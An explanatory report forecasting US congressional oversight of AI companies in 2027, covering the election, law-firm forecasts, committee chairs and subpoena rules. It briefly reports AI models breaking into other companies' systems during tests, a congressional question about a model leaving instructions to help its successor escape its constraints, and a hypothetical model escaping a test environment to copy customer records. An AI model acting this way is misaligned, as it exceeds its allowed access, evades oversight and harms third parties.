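# Expected congressional oversight hearings on AI companies in 2027

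## What is planned for 2027, and how firm are the plans?

In congressional oversight, the US Congress investigates what government agencies, companies or people have done. It uses letters, interviews, public hearings and subpoenas, which are formal orders to hand over documents or testify. In November 2026 the Democratic Party won both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Its members take charge of the committees that hold these powers on 3 January 2027, and several have promised to use them on AI companies. These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Nvidia, the leading seller of the chips that AI models run on.

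As of early December 2026, no committee appears to have announced a date or witness list for a 2027 hearing on AI companies. This is little reason to doubt that hearings will happen, since the Democrats who would call them do not yet chair any committees. But every account of what will happen in 2027 rests on evidence less firm than a published schedule.

### The election, and how far AI figured in it

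By 4 December Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats and led Republicans by 87, with two races still uncalled (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). This is the largest House majority since 1990, when Democrats won 267 seats. In the Senate, the Democratic caucus will have 56 of the 100 seats (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026). Reports from the first days after the election give lower numbers because several states were still counting. For example, a 5 November client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), gave the Democrats "at least 54" Senate seats.

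With these majorities, Democrats can investigate but can't override a presidential veto on their own. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, and Democrats are well short of both. Donald Trump's message on election night was the single word "VETO". Hearings and subpoenas don't need the president's signature. Morrison Foerster thinks comprehensive AI legislation is unlikely and expects Congress to turn to hearings and other oversight requests instead.

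Polling is mixed on whether voters wanted any of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres (the warehouses of servers that run AI) weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at one percent. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that figure and also that, when the same polling asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

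The two polls probably measured different things, since a voter can say that data centres mattered a great deal and still name something else, such as food prices, as the reason for a vote. The evidence on voters' attitudes is more consistent than the evidence on their motives. Morrison Foerster cite 76% of voters opposed to a data centre in their own community and 57% who believe AI will do more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found big majorities against local data centres. Mills noted that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had run on hard-line positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*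 (2026) found that well-funded campaign groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

Much of this anger is about buildings and electricity bills. A hearing on power costs would be more popular than one on how AI labs test their models, and that may affect which AI hearings committee chairs schedule first.

### What changes on 3 January

Congress does most of its investigating through committees. Each has a chair from the majority party, who sets its agenda, and a ranking member, who leads the minority's side and usually cannot issue subpoenas. Republicans chair every committee until the 119th Congress ends on 3 January. The weeks between the election and that date are called the lame-duck period. The parties switch roles when the 120th Congress convenes.

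On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a House Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters about AI models that had broken into other companies' real systems during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed such incidents. One letter asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. Another, with 29 signatures, put 23 questions to OpenAI and asked for answers by 24 August. Anthropic received a similar letter with 22 signatures. Casar complained in his letters that neither company had released the logs of its incident. But as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026) explained, members of the minority cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. The hearings therefore depended on Johnson and the Republican chairs, and the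 two companies could choose whether to answer the questions or release the logs.

A letter from a chair may contain the very same questions. The recipient reads it differently, because the chair can follow it with a subpoena. A company that ignores a letter risks bad publicity, while one that defies a valid subpoena risks a finding of contempt of Congress, which is an offence. (Enforcement is slow and both sides usually prefer to bargain, so "cannot be ignored" is a statement about law more than about speed.)

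No rule fixes the order of an investigation, but most follow a similar sequence. The committee first sends a document request, a letter asking for records that has no legal force. Before or alongside it, the committee may send a preservation letter, which asks the company not to destroy records it might want later. If the company withholds records, the committee can subpoena them. After reading the records, staff question people in private, either in transcribed interviews, which are normally voluntary, or in depositions, which are under oath and which the committee can compel. The public hearing usually comes after this, when members already know much of what the witness will say. At the end, the committee may publish a report or refer the matter to the executive branch, for instance to prosecutors.

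Holland & Knight (2024), another law firm, listed most of these powers and said that the tool committees use most often, and most effectively, is publicity. The inquiry into Nvidia supports this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sat for a closed-door interview with House members on 1 December that lasted nearly 12 hours. That evening, members who had attended told reporters much of what they had heard. Two days later Huang testified publicly before the Senate, where similar information came out. By 4 December the House committees had released the 253-page transcript, which was the source for the headline of NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

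### Open inquiries, promises and forecasts

Investigations already under way are the firmest evidence about 2027, and the Nvidia inquiry is the best example. It grew out of press reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted Huang, and out of a longer dispute over export controls, the US rules on which goods, including advanced AI chips, may go abroad and to whom. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly, as Lau and colleagues recount. The committees questioning him have Republican chairs, three of whom said publicly that his return did not settle the national security questions. With that much support in both parties, the inquiry has a good chance of continuing after the majority changes, although the new chairs will decide what to keep.

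Two other official actions involve AI but are not plans for congressional hearings in 2027. The House Oversight Committee listed a hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), for 2 December, in the lame-duck period and under the outgoing majority. It does not commit the next chair to anything. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. That investigation is open and may matter a good deal to both companies, but the agency runs it, not Congress.

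Promises are far more common. The two that lawyers were quickest to quote came within hours of the election results. Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair the House Oversight Committee, said "Lawyer up", and Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, said "Subpoenas." Neither statement mentions AI, and *US Rep. Garcia outlines investigative priorities as next House Oversight Chair* (Aragon, 2026) reported Garcia's as a warning to Trump administration officials. The White House also took it that way. Its counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to Garcia on 9 November that the administration expected Congress to investigate "within settled constitutional limits" (Skinner, *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*, 2026). Garcia has also promised hearings on "day one" of a Democratic House, but these concern the Jeffrey Epstein case (Neukam, *Democrats Vow 'Day One' Epstein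 Hearings if They Flip House*, 2026). These statements are good evidence that the new majority will investigate aggressively, but weak evidence that AI companies will be among its first targets.

For a fuller record there is a running tracker at the news and analysis site Tech Policy Press, Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), which collects lawmakers' statements in their own words. In the version of 24 November it sorts them under ten headings:

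- AI companies and policy
- Nvidia and chips
- Data centres
- Surveillance, the Department of Homeland Security and immigration enforcement
- Science and government technology
- White House and industry ties
- Elon Musk, SpaceX and Starlink
- Platforms, privacy and elections
- The Federal Communications Commission and media
- Broad oversight agenda

The newest entries, from 22 and 23 November, are all about Nvidia and are more specific than the election-night slogans. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation into business malfeasance by NVIDIA" and into the Commerce Department. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the party would use its full power to investigate Huang and other Nvidia executives. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the company's executives and board still owed Congress answers on export controls. Senator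 Andy Kim was the most specific, calling for Huang, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee. Huang has since appeared in the Senate. Lutnick had come off the witness list for a Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, which leaves his testimony for the new majority to seek.

Other demands target the companies that build the models. Casar's August letter to the Speaker is the most specific about what a hearing should cover: what caused the security incidents, whether the companies were negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. Johnson will no longer be able to refuse, but a member of the majority who is not a chair still has to persuade one, and Casar's letter only asked someone else to act. Senator Ed Markey was less specific. When an X user proposed on election night that technology executives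 face "televised trials", Markey replied that someone would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Markey was joking, but he is about to join the majority, and the White House counsel's letter to Garcia also objected to his comments.

Democrats have not decided who would conduct the oversight. Lau and colleagues report that Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. Schumer has not taken a position on a joint House-Senate committee.

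Forecasts by outsiders are the weakest evidence, because outsiders cannot call hearings. The law firm Morrison Foerster tells clients to expect committees across Congress to hold hearings with technology and AI leaders. Before the election, the law firm Wiley predicted in a client alert, *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, that scrutiny of data centres and related AI infrastructure would intensify whichever party won. Law firms sell preparation for investigations, so they have a reason to predict many of them. Their forecasts are still useful as interpretations of letters that committee members have already sent.

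### The expected timetable

Incoming Democratic chairs can already send letters and preservation requests, before they take over in January. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns that a company's answer to an informal request now will shape the record later. Jamie Raskin, in line to chair the House Judiciary Committee, has been in talks with the party's House leaders over which committee will investigate what, and plans to use the last two months of 2026 to decide which subjects deserve public hearings first. Any dates for AI hearings will come from talks like these.

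After 3 January the committees must organise and adopt their rules, including those on subpoenas, so Morrison Foerster expects subpoenas early in the year but not on the first day. Committees can send letters sooner. Before Republicans took over the House in January 2023, their incoming chairs' staffs had been at work for months and were preparing to send document requests as soon as the chairs took over, according to Inside Political Law's *Congressional Investigations in the 118th Congress* (2022). If this happened again, AI companies would receive the first formal requests in January. Hearings with willing witnesses could follow within weeks. Public testimony would come later in the year if an executive resisted or a committee wanted to read the documents first.

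## What did the law firms predict?

Most published forecasts about 2027 come from law firms with offices in Washington. They usually appear as client alerts, which are short free articles that warn companies of a legal risk and often say whom to call about it. At least ten firms published one in 2026. Firms that wrote before the November election also had to cover a possible Republican win, so the alerts from the two weeks after it are more definite. Only one of them is mainly about AI.

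### The main forecasts

Morrison Foerster published its forecast on 5 November, two days after the vote. It expects four concerns to drive investigations: affordability, federal power and civil liberties, alleged corruption, and national security. The firm thinks AI cuts across all four. It expects hearings with "technology and AI leaders" and scrutiny of data centres' energy costs and of chip exports, but it doesn't say what the AI leaders would have to answer for. It expects the hearings to take place in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and three Senate committees: Banking, Commerce, and Energy and Natural Resources. The firm also expects state attorneys general to pursue the same companies, partly because Democrats took that office from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas. The attorneys general could use committee reports as a guide.

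The law firm WilmerHale published two alerts. The first, *After the Election* (2026), came out on 6 November and concerns companies in general. It mentions AI once, in a list of subjects on which Democrats may want to legislate. Democrats spent 2026 sending letters that companies could ignore. The firm's main prediction is that soon after Democrats take control, committees will turn those inquiries into formal investigations with subpoena power.

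The second, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), came out on 17 November and is the most detailed of all the forecasts on AI. It predicts five trends, the first being more congressional oversight. Most of that section is about the government. WilmerHale expects Democrats to question the Commerce Department about how it licensed chip exports and what has become of the federal body that evaluates AI models (once the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed twice). The Pentagon would face questions about AI in military planning, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about its response to AI-enabled attacks.

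Companies come second. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, how they test models before release, decide on their uses and monitor them afterwards. Deployers, which use those models in their own products, would get similar questions. The firm also expects narrower questions about hosting Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), testing models for bias, and donations to Donald Trump's White House ballroom.

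Also on 17 November, Fortune published *Corporate leaders should prepare for a new era of congressional scrutiny*, an opinion article by three partners at the law firm Latham & Watkins (Siskel, McQuaid and Le, 2026). The partners say little about AI companies in particular, but they think that these companies and social media platforms "may face pressure over safety and protecting kids online". They also think data centres could face questions about household electricity bills and about their dealings with utilities and local governments. More interestingly, they expect committees to turn to businesses because the administration will refuse Congress's requests, and businesses have their own copies of their correspondence with it.

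Foley & Lardner's *What the Midterm Elections Mean for Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, which predates the election, includes AI in a long list of sectors that can expect "continued scrutiny". The firm doesn't predict hearings on any particular AI subject.

| Forecast | Subjects relevant to AI | Companies or sectors | Committees | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison Foerster, 5 November | Data centre energy costs, chip exports | Technology and AI leaders | House Energy and Commerce; Senate Banking, Commerce, and Energy and Natural Resources | Letters now, subpoenas early in 2027 |
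| WilmerHale, 6 November | AI and technology, without detail | Companies in general | House Oversight and Senate Finance, through their incoming chairs | Soon after 3 January |
| WilmerHale, 17 November | Chip exports, military AI, cyberattacks, model testing, Chinese open-weight models, bias, donations | Frontier developers, and deployers in all industries | None for AI oversight; it names agencies instead | Early in the new Congress |
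| Siskel and colleagues, 17 November | Safety, children online, electricity bills | AI companies, social media platforms, data centres | House Oversight, through its incoming chair | From January |
| Foley & Lardner, before the election | AI, without detail | Many sectors, from healthcare to consumer products | None | The next Congress |

### Where they agree and where one firm stands alone

The firms that wrote after the election expect hearings early in the year but give no dates. They also agree that the best guide to what comes next is what Democrats asked about while in the minority. Siskel and colleagues reason that committee staff have already done the work on those subjects and obtained their members' approval where they needed it. They add that lawmakers have begun resending months-old letters.

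All the firms expect questions about companies' ties to the administration. In April, Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) put companies that had "engaged substantially with the Trump administration" at the top of its list of likely targets. K&L Gates' *Congressional Investigations* (2026) made a similar prediction in August, citing dozens of Democratic letters on settlements, ballroom donations and partnerships with Trump-affiliated companies. An AI company that has donated to the ballroom or sold models to the Pentagon therefore has reason to expect a letter because of its ties to the administration as well as its work on AI.

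King & Spalding's *Where Do We Go From Here* (2026), written before the election, also supports the argument that companies will stand in for the administration. It predicted that committees would first send document requests to agencies, the agencies would resist, and the inquiries would then "quickly turn" to the private sector. If that is right, committees will ask some AI companies for records mainly because the Commerce Department or the Pentagon has withheld its own copies. The administration may try to block these requests too. The Justice Department issued a memo between July and September arguing that it could shield certain presidential communications with private parties from Congress.

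The predictions differ more on what AI executives would have to talk about. WilmerHale and Siskel and colleagues both name safety. Morrison Foerster names electricity and chips, which would bring in Nvidia and data centre owners sooner than the labs that train models. Both predictions could come true, since Congress has enough committees to cover all these topics. But a company like Anthropic would prepare quite differently for a hearing on power bills than for one on how it tests its models.

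Only WilmerHale predicts "enhanced scrutiny" of companies that host Chinese open-weight models. This would reach beyond the labs to cloud providers and any business that has built a product on a free Chinese model. WilmerHale is also the only firm to say that lawmakers may ask about bias testing, especially where a model's bias matches a foreign government's narratives. It warns that this could put companies in a difficult position. The firm cites no letter or statement for either prediction, whereas its prediction about chip exports links to an inquiry that Democrats have already opened.

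Before the election, Foley & Lardner suggested that one committee might investigate whether a company's practices were biased while another investigated whether the company had changed those practices under improper political pressure. A lab that retrained its model after complaints of bias could face both inquiries, and an answer that satisfied one committee might give the other evidence against the lab.

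### Why one party's control could mean several inquiries

WilmerHale predicts "a more decentralized and competitive oversight environment" if a party controls both chambers than if it controls only the House.

The firm reasons that Democrats will chair every committee in both chambers from January, and that many of those chairs can claim some part of a subject like AI. A model that breaks into another company's systems could interest committees that handle cybersecurity, consumer protection and national security. The size of the majority also lets leaders put more Democrats on each committee, and many of the new members will want quick results and a national profile before the 2028 presidential election. A televised hearing with a well-known chief executive offers both. So chairs will compete for the same witnesses, and the firm tells companies not to assume that settling with one committee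 ends the matter with the others.

The Nvidia inquiry is a small test, since Republicans have controlled both chambers throughout it. According to Hendrix and Jackson, three House committees (Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and the select committee on China) arranged to question Jensen Huang in a single interview, while the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a separate hearing for 3 December. Among incoming Democrats, Jamie Raskin's talks on dividing up subjects suggest coordination, but the lobbying against a special AI panel suggests the kind of rivalry WilmerHale describes.

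### More hearings, or more laws?

Morrison Foerster expects more hearings because it thinks a comprehensive AI law is unlikely, and members who promised voters action on AI will still want to show that they did something. Siskel and colleagues make the same argument about Democratic priorities in general.

Morrison Foerster had made this argument before the election. *AI Trends for 2026*, published under its MoFo Tech imprint, gave "divided government" and a lack of consensus on AI law as reasons to expect more oversight of the industry in 2026, although Republicans held the White House and both chambers that year. It predicted investigations into subjects including export controls, data centres, child safety and jobs. The forecast was fairly accurate. Congress did investigate Nvidia over export controls, and the firm found both parties targeting data centres and AI in the third quarter.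 But as late as August, Greg Casar was asking the Speaker for a hearing with the heads of the largest AI companies. The failure to pass a law had not been enough to produce that hearing while the majority was unwilling to call it.

WilmerHale seems to disagree about legislation, as the second trend it lists is a "dramatic uptick" in state and federal legislative activity. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, went further the morning after the election, writing in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation "now looks much more likely".

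These views conflict less than they appear to. Legislative activity includes bills that Congress passes and Trump vetoes, as well as state bills, which he can't veto. A year with both would confirm WilmerHale's prediction without contradicting Morrison Foerster's. Hashim's claim that a comprehensive federal law is "much more likely" could also be true while the law remains unlikely, for example if its chance rose from 5% to 20%.

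The firms differ on what hearings are for. Morrison Foerster sees them largely as a substitute for legislation. WilmerHale expects committees to use investigations to prepare laws, by building a factual record, finding gaps in existing rules and winning public support. A chair who has given up on legislation mostly needs a famous witness and embarrassing documents, but one drafting a bill also needs engineers who can explain how testing works, and may care what companies think of the text. WilmerHale therefore sees a chance for companies to influence policy, which a purely punitive hearing would not offer.

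Both accounts imply more hearings, so that prediction doesn't depend on who is right about the law. It would be doubtful only if Congress and the president quickly agreed on an AI bill and members then lost interest, and neither seems likely.

### How reliable are the forecasts?

On 8 October, Law360's *Firms Gear Up For Expected Surge In Congressional Probes* (2026) reported that law firms in Washington had been expanding their congressional investigations practices all year in anticipation of a Democratic win. A firm that hires investigators before an election presumably believes its own forecast, but after hiring them it also has a financial interest in clients believing it.

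Many of the alerts double as advertisements. Foley & Lardner's alert recommends a team that combines lobbyists with lawyers, a service the firm sells, and ends by inviting readers to contact its investigations team. Quinn Emanuel's *Congressional Investigations After the Midterms* (2026) is labeled "Attorney Advertising". In Morrison Foerster's webinar *AI in the Spotlight* (2026), scheduled for 10 December, the two heads of its congressional investigations practice will discuss which AI issues and committees to watch. This doesn't make the forecasts false, but the firms have a commercial incentive to predict congressional scrutiny.

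The firms' use of one quote shows how much the audience shapes the message. Morrison Foerster, WilmerHale and Siskel and colleagues all quote Robert Garcia's "Lawyer up" as a warning to companies. Covington's *Lawyer Up* (2026), published the day after the election, quotes the same words and concludes that conservative organisations and donors should expect to be the focus, though Garcia named neither group. The firms also rely on the same statements and letters, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had found its own sources.

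The firms do have knowledge that outsiders lack. WilmerHale's *What Companies Need to Know to Prepare for the Next Congress* (2026) describes a client event that the firm hosted on 24 September with Invariant, a lobbying and communications firm, and two senior committee lawyers. One of the lawyers, Will McAuliffe, was chief oversight counsel for the Democrats on House Energy and Commerce, a committee that Morrison Foerster expects to be central on AI. The panel agreed that affordability and accountability would be major themes for both parties, and that committees look for places where they think agencies have stopped enforcing the rules. Among Latham's lawyers, Siskel was White House counsel to Joe Biden, McQuaid was a deputy counsel to Barack Obama, and Le led investigations for the majority on the Senate Intelligence Committee. They have seen these inquiries from the inside, and that experience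 is also their selling point to clients.

The best evidence in the alerts is the letters members of Congress have already sent, which readers can check without trusting the firms. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026), from 29 October, lists the Democratic letters of July to September by sender and subject, including Elizabeth Warren's July request to the Pentagon and technology companies for their AI contracts. On safety, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one question in Casar's letter to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Since members have already asked something that specific, a prediction that Congress will ask about model testing looks fairly safe.

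Letters take little effort to send, however. Morrison Foerster counts hundreds from Democratic committee leaders in 2026, and committees can't hold hundreds of major investigations. Much of what the firm lists in its *Quarterly* is unrelated to AI: ballroom donations, loans to minerals companies, drug prices, and private investment firms in the insurance business. Those subjects will compete with AI for staff and hearing days, and the law firms say almost nothing in their alerts about which would get priority.

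The forecasts are also hard to prove wrong because the firms write that lawmakers "may" ask and companies "could" face questions, and none gives a probability. Even the change of majority in the House was fairly easy to predict. Morgan Lewis' *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) noted in August that the president's party had lost House seats in all but two midterms since 1938, and Republicans had few to spare. Only the specific predictions, such as Morrison Foerster's list of four committees and its expectation of subpoenas early in the year, could clearly be proved wrong.

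## Which committees would investigate, and who would lead them?

AI companies fall within the jurisdiction of many congressional committees, and no single committee is in charge of AI. A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects that House or Senate rules assign to it. OpenAI could answer to one committee because consumers use ChatGPT, to another because the Pentagon buys its models, and to a third because its data centres use a lot of electricity.

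The table lists the committees with the clearest claims to investigate AI companies and the Democrat most likely to chair each. As of early December, Democrats do not appear to have formally chosen any of these chairs.

| Committee | What it covers | Likely chair, and how firm |
|---|---|---|
| House Oversight | The whole federal government and those who deal with it | Robert Garcia, widely treated as the incoming chair |
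| House Energy and Commerce | Energy, telecoms, health, consumer protection | Frank Pallone, now ranking member |
| House Judiciary | Courts, criminal law, competition law | Jamie Raskin, in line |
| House Science | Federal research and technical standards | Zoe Lofgren, declared candidate |
| House Intelligence | Spy agencies and foreign intelligence threats | Jim Himes, now ranking member, if the Speaker keeps him |
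| House Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy and export controls | Gregory Meeks, in line |
| House select committee on China | Competition with the Chinese government | Nobody, unless the House renews the committee |
| Senate Commerce | Consumer protection, communications, science | Maria Cantwell, now ranking member |
| Senate Judiciary | Justice Department, courts, competition law | Sheldon Whitehouse, who plans to take the post |
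| Senate Banking | Banks, securities markets, export controls | Elizabeth Warren, now ranking member |
| Senate Finance | Taxes, trade, federal health programmes | Ron Wyden, now ranking member |
| Senate Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and the workings of government | Open, since the ranking member is retiring |
| Its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | Almost any serious wrongdoing | Richard Blumenthal, now ranking member |

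### How firm are the names?

Senate Democrats pick chairs based on seniority, party rules and internal votes, and seniority usually counts most, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block dated the day after the election. Warren, Wyden and Cantwell are therefore fairly safe guesses for chairs. On 2 December, CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* listed Warren among those poised to become chairs.

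The next day Schumer announced his leadership team for the 120th Congress (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). The list covers only party posts, so it didn't settle the matter. For example, it names Warren as chair of the Democratic Steering Committee, a party body that can't issue subpoenas.

Two of the Senate committees in the table will lose their senior Democrat. Dick Durbin is retiring from Judiciary, and Jenner & Block reports that Whitehouse plans to succeed him. Gary Peters, the ranking member of Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, did not run again in 2026. Maggie Hassan is next in seniority there, but she could prefer another post.

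Seniority matters less among House Democrats, who vote on their committee leaders. Garcia was only in his second term when he won the top Democratic seat on Oversight in 2025, ahead of much longer-serving colleagues. His staff already call him the incoming chairman in the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026). Lofgren was more careful, presenting herself as a candidate in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). The Intelligence Committee is an exception because the Speaker appoints its members and chair, so Hakeem Jeffries will decide whether Himes leads it.

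### What have the likely chairs said about AI?

Pallone has done the most detailed work on how companies use AI on their customers. In 2026 he asked more than two dozen companies what personal data they collect and how they set prices, and he later extended the inquiry to airlines. He is investigating surveillance pricing, in which a company uses what it knows about a person to decide what to charge them. The law firm Wiley describes the inquiry in *TMT Companies Should Prepare for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

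Pallone's committee would also be well placed to hold hearings on data centres. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce claims the "broadest jurisdiction of any congressional authorizing committee" (authorizing committees write the laws behind federal programmes). In September, under its Republican chair, one of its subcommittees held a hearing on drinking water bills that also covered data centres' water needs. The committee has many other responsibilities, however, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects the change of majority to reshape its oversight of broadband as well.

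Garcia uses "corporate corruption" to mean business practices that he thinks harm consumers and workers. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, predicts that this will include surveillance pricing and the misuse of personal data. Garcia's most direct recent comment on an AI company was about Nvidia, when he objected to a president taking part in the board decisions of a company in which that president had invested. He was more concerned with Trump's conduct than with Nvidia's technology.

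The members who have shown the most interest in how AI companies test their models lead other committees. In 2024 Cantwell co-sponsored a bill to establish in law the federal body that evaluates AI models. Blumenthal chaired the 2023 Senate hearing at which OpenAI's Sam Altman first testified, and in 2025 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed making developers submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme. Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, is more sceptical of some safety rules. She opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, partly because she thought it neglected harms that AI was already causing. A hearing led by Lofgren on the Science Committee might therefore be friendlier to the labs than a hearing led by Blumenthal, though she may have changed her mind since the 2026 break-ins.

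Warren has focused on Nvidia and export controls, and wants the administration to explain which officials gave "input" on Jensen Huang's return. Meeks has promised to investigate the Iran war, operations in Venezuela, and military strikes in the Caribbean and Pacific. His interest in AI companies would mainly concern export controls and China.

Wyden has proposed several versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019, which would make large companies assess how automated decisions affect people. Senate Finance, which handles taxes and trade, is an odd place to pursue that. Raskin and Whitehouse don't appear to have promised any inquiry into AI companies. Raskin's recent criticism of the Federal Communications Commission, for instance, was about how it treats broadcasters. Both are well placed to investigate AI, but there is little evidence they will do so early.

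In a broader forecast in August, K&L Gates noted that Republicans had mostly asked AI companies about supply chains and Chinese influence. The firm expected Democrats to care more about the environment, consumers, jobs, and companies' finances and dealings with the administration, but did not include model safety in that list. The forecast already looks partly out of date because the Nvidia affair has since pushed chips and China much higher up the Democratic agenda.

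### Who can issue a subpoena?

A chair's interest in AI matters more if the chair can demand documents without anyone's permission. Most House chairs may issue subpoenas alone under the current rules, according to Jenner & Block. At Oversight, Garcia would first have to consult the ranking Republican, but he could ignore any objection. K&L Gates says this requirement "imposes little meaningful limitation".

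Senate rules are stricter. According to Jenner & Block, the current rules work as follows:

- **Judiciary, Banking, Commerce and Finance:** the chair generally needs either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote.
- **Health, Education, Labor and Pensions:** the committee must approve a subpoena by majority vote. (This committee could claim hearings on AI and jobs.)
- **Homeland Security and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations:** the chair can act alone after notifying the ranking member.

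Wyden's election-night promise of "Subpoenas" is therefore harder to keep than Garcia's "Lawyer up". If the senior Republican on Finance refuses to agree to a subpoena, Wyden has to put it to a committee vote. Democrats will have a majority on the committee, so he should win if they stay united. But a vote takes time and gives the company a chance to lobby individual members, and one or two doubtful Democrats could be enough to block the subpoena.

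Republicans may not always refuse. Hawley held a hearing on AI surveillance pricing in August and called the practice "one of the biggest scams in American history". A Republican who agrees with him would have little reason to protect the companies involved.

These rules expire with the 119th Congress, and each committee will adopt its own new rules in January. K&L Gates thinks House Oversight is unlikely to limit its own chair. Senate Democrats could make subpoenas easier to issue, but that would set a precedent for future Republican chairs to do the same.

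K&L Gates thinks Democrats could also heavily outnumber Republicans on the main House investigating committees. Executives would then have fewer Republicans to rely on for sympathetic questions.

### Example: a model breaks into another company

Suppose a frontier developer is testing a new model's hacking skills in an environment it wrongly believes is sealed off from the internet. The model breaks into the systems of an unrelated retailer and copies customer records. Something like this happened several times in 2026. The table shows how different committees could claim jurisdiction over the case, with hypothetical requests from each.

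| Committee | Ground for its claim | What it would probably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Consumer protection and data privacy | What records the model copied, and when the retailer's customers found out |
| House Science | The federal institute that writes standards for AI testing | The design of the test, and why the barrier to the internet failed |
| House Oversight | Federal agencies that use the model or knew of the break-in | The developer's emails with officials, and its government contracts |
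| House and Senate Judiciary | Computer crime law and the Justice Department | Who authorised the test, and whether prosecutors looked into it |
| Senate Commerce | Consumer protection, and also technical standards | Much of what both Energy and Commerce and Science had asked for in the House |
| Senate Homeland Security and its investigations subcommittee | Cybersecurity, and computer fraud | The full logs, and any warnings from staff before the test |
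| Senate Banking | Disclosure to investors, if either company has publicly traded shares | What executives told shareholders, and whether anyone sold shares first |

Members of the Judiciary committees might want to know whether federal computer crime law needs changing, which they can't easily learn from the logs alone. The law mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and here no person may have intended the break-in.

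Small changes to the facts would bring in more committees. If the model had attacked a foreign company, House Foreign Affairs could take an interest. If a foreign government had obtained the model or the logs, House Intelligence would probably want a classified briefing. If the victim had been a medical billing company, Senate Finance could claim the case because it oversees Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

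That last possibility has a close precedent. After hackers crippled Change Healthcare, a medical payments company, in 2024, the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, testified before Senate Finance and a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on the same day. Different parties controlled the two committees.

Senate Commerce has the best claim on the subject because it covers both consumer harm and testing standards, but it may be slower to issue a subpoena because Cantwell would need Republican consent or a vote. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has less expertise in technical standards, but Blumenthal could issue a subpoena alone. If a developer refused to release its logs, the subcommittee would be a good place to send the case.

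### How do leaders divide the work?

Committees divide much of the work in private conversations, such as the talks between Raskin and the House leadership that Morrison Foerster reported. Raskin also met Whitehouse in the months before the election, though there is no sign that they discussed AI. If both become chairs, the two Judiciary committees could agree that one will examine, for example, competition between AI companies while the other looks at the Justice Department.

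House leaders also have formal tools, starting with the rules package the House adopts in January. It sets up the committees and can create select committees for particular subjects. Each standing committee then sends House Oversight a plan of what it intends to investigate. These plans will be some of the first official evidence of which committees want to oversee AI. They should show many overlaps but won't remove them, because two committees can list the same company and both investigate it.

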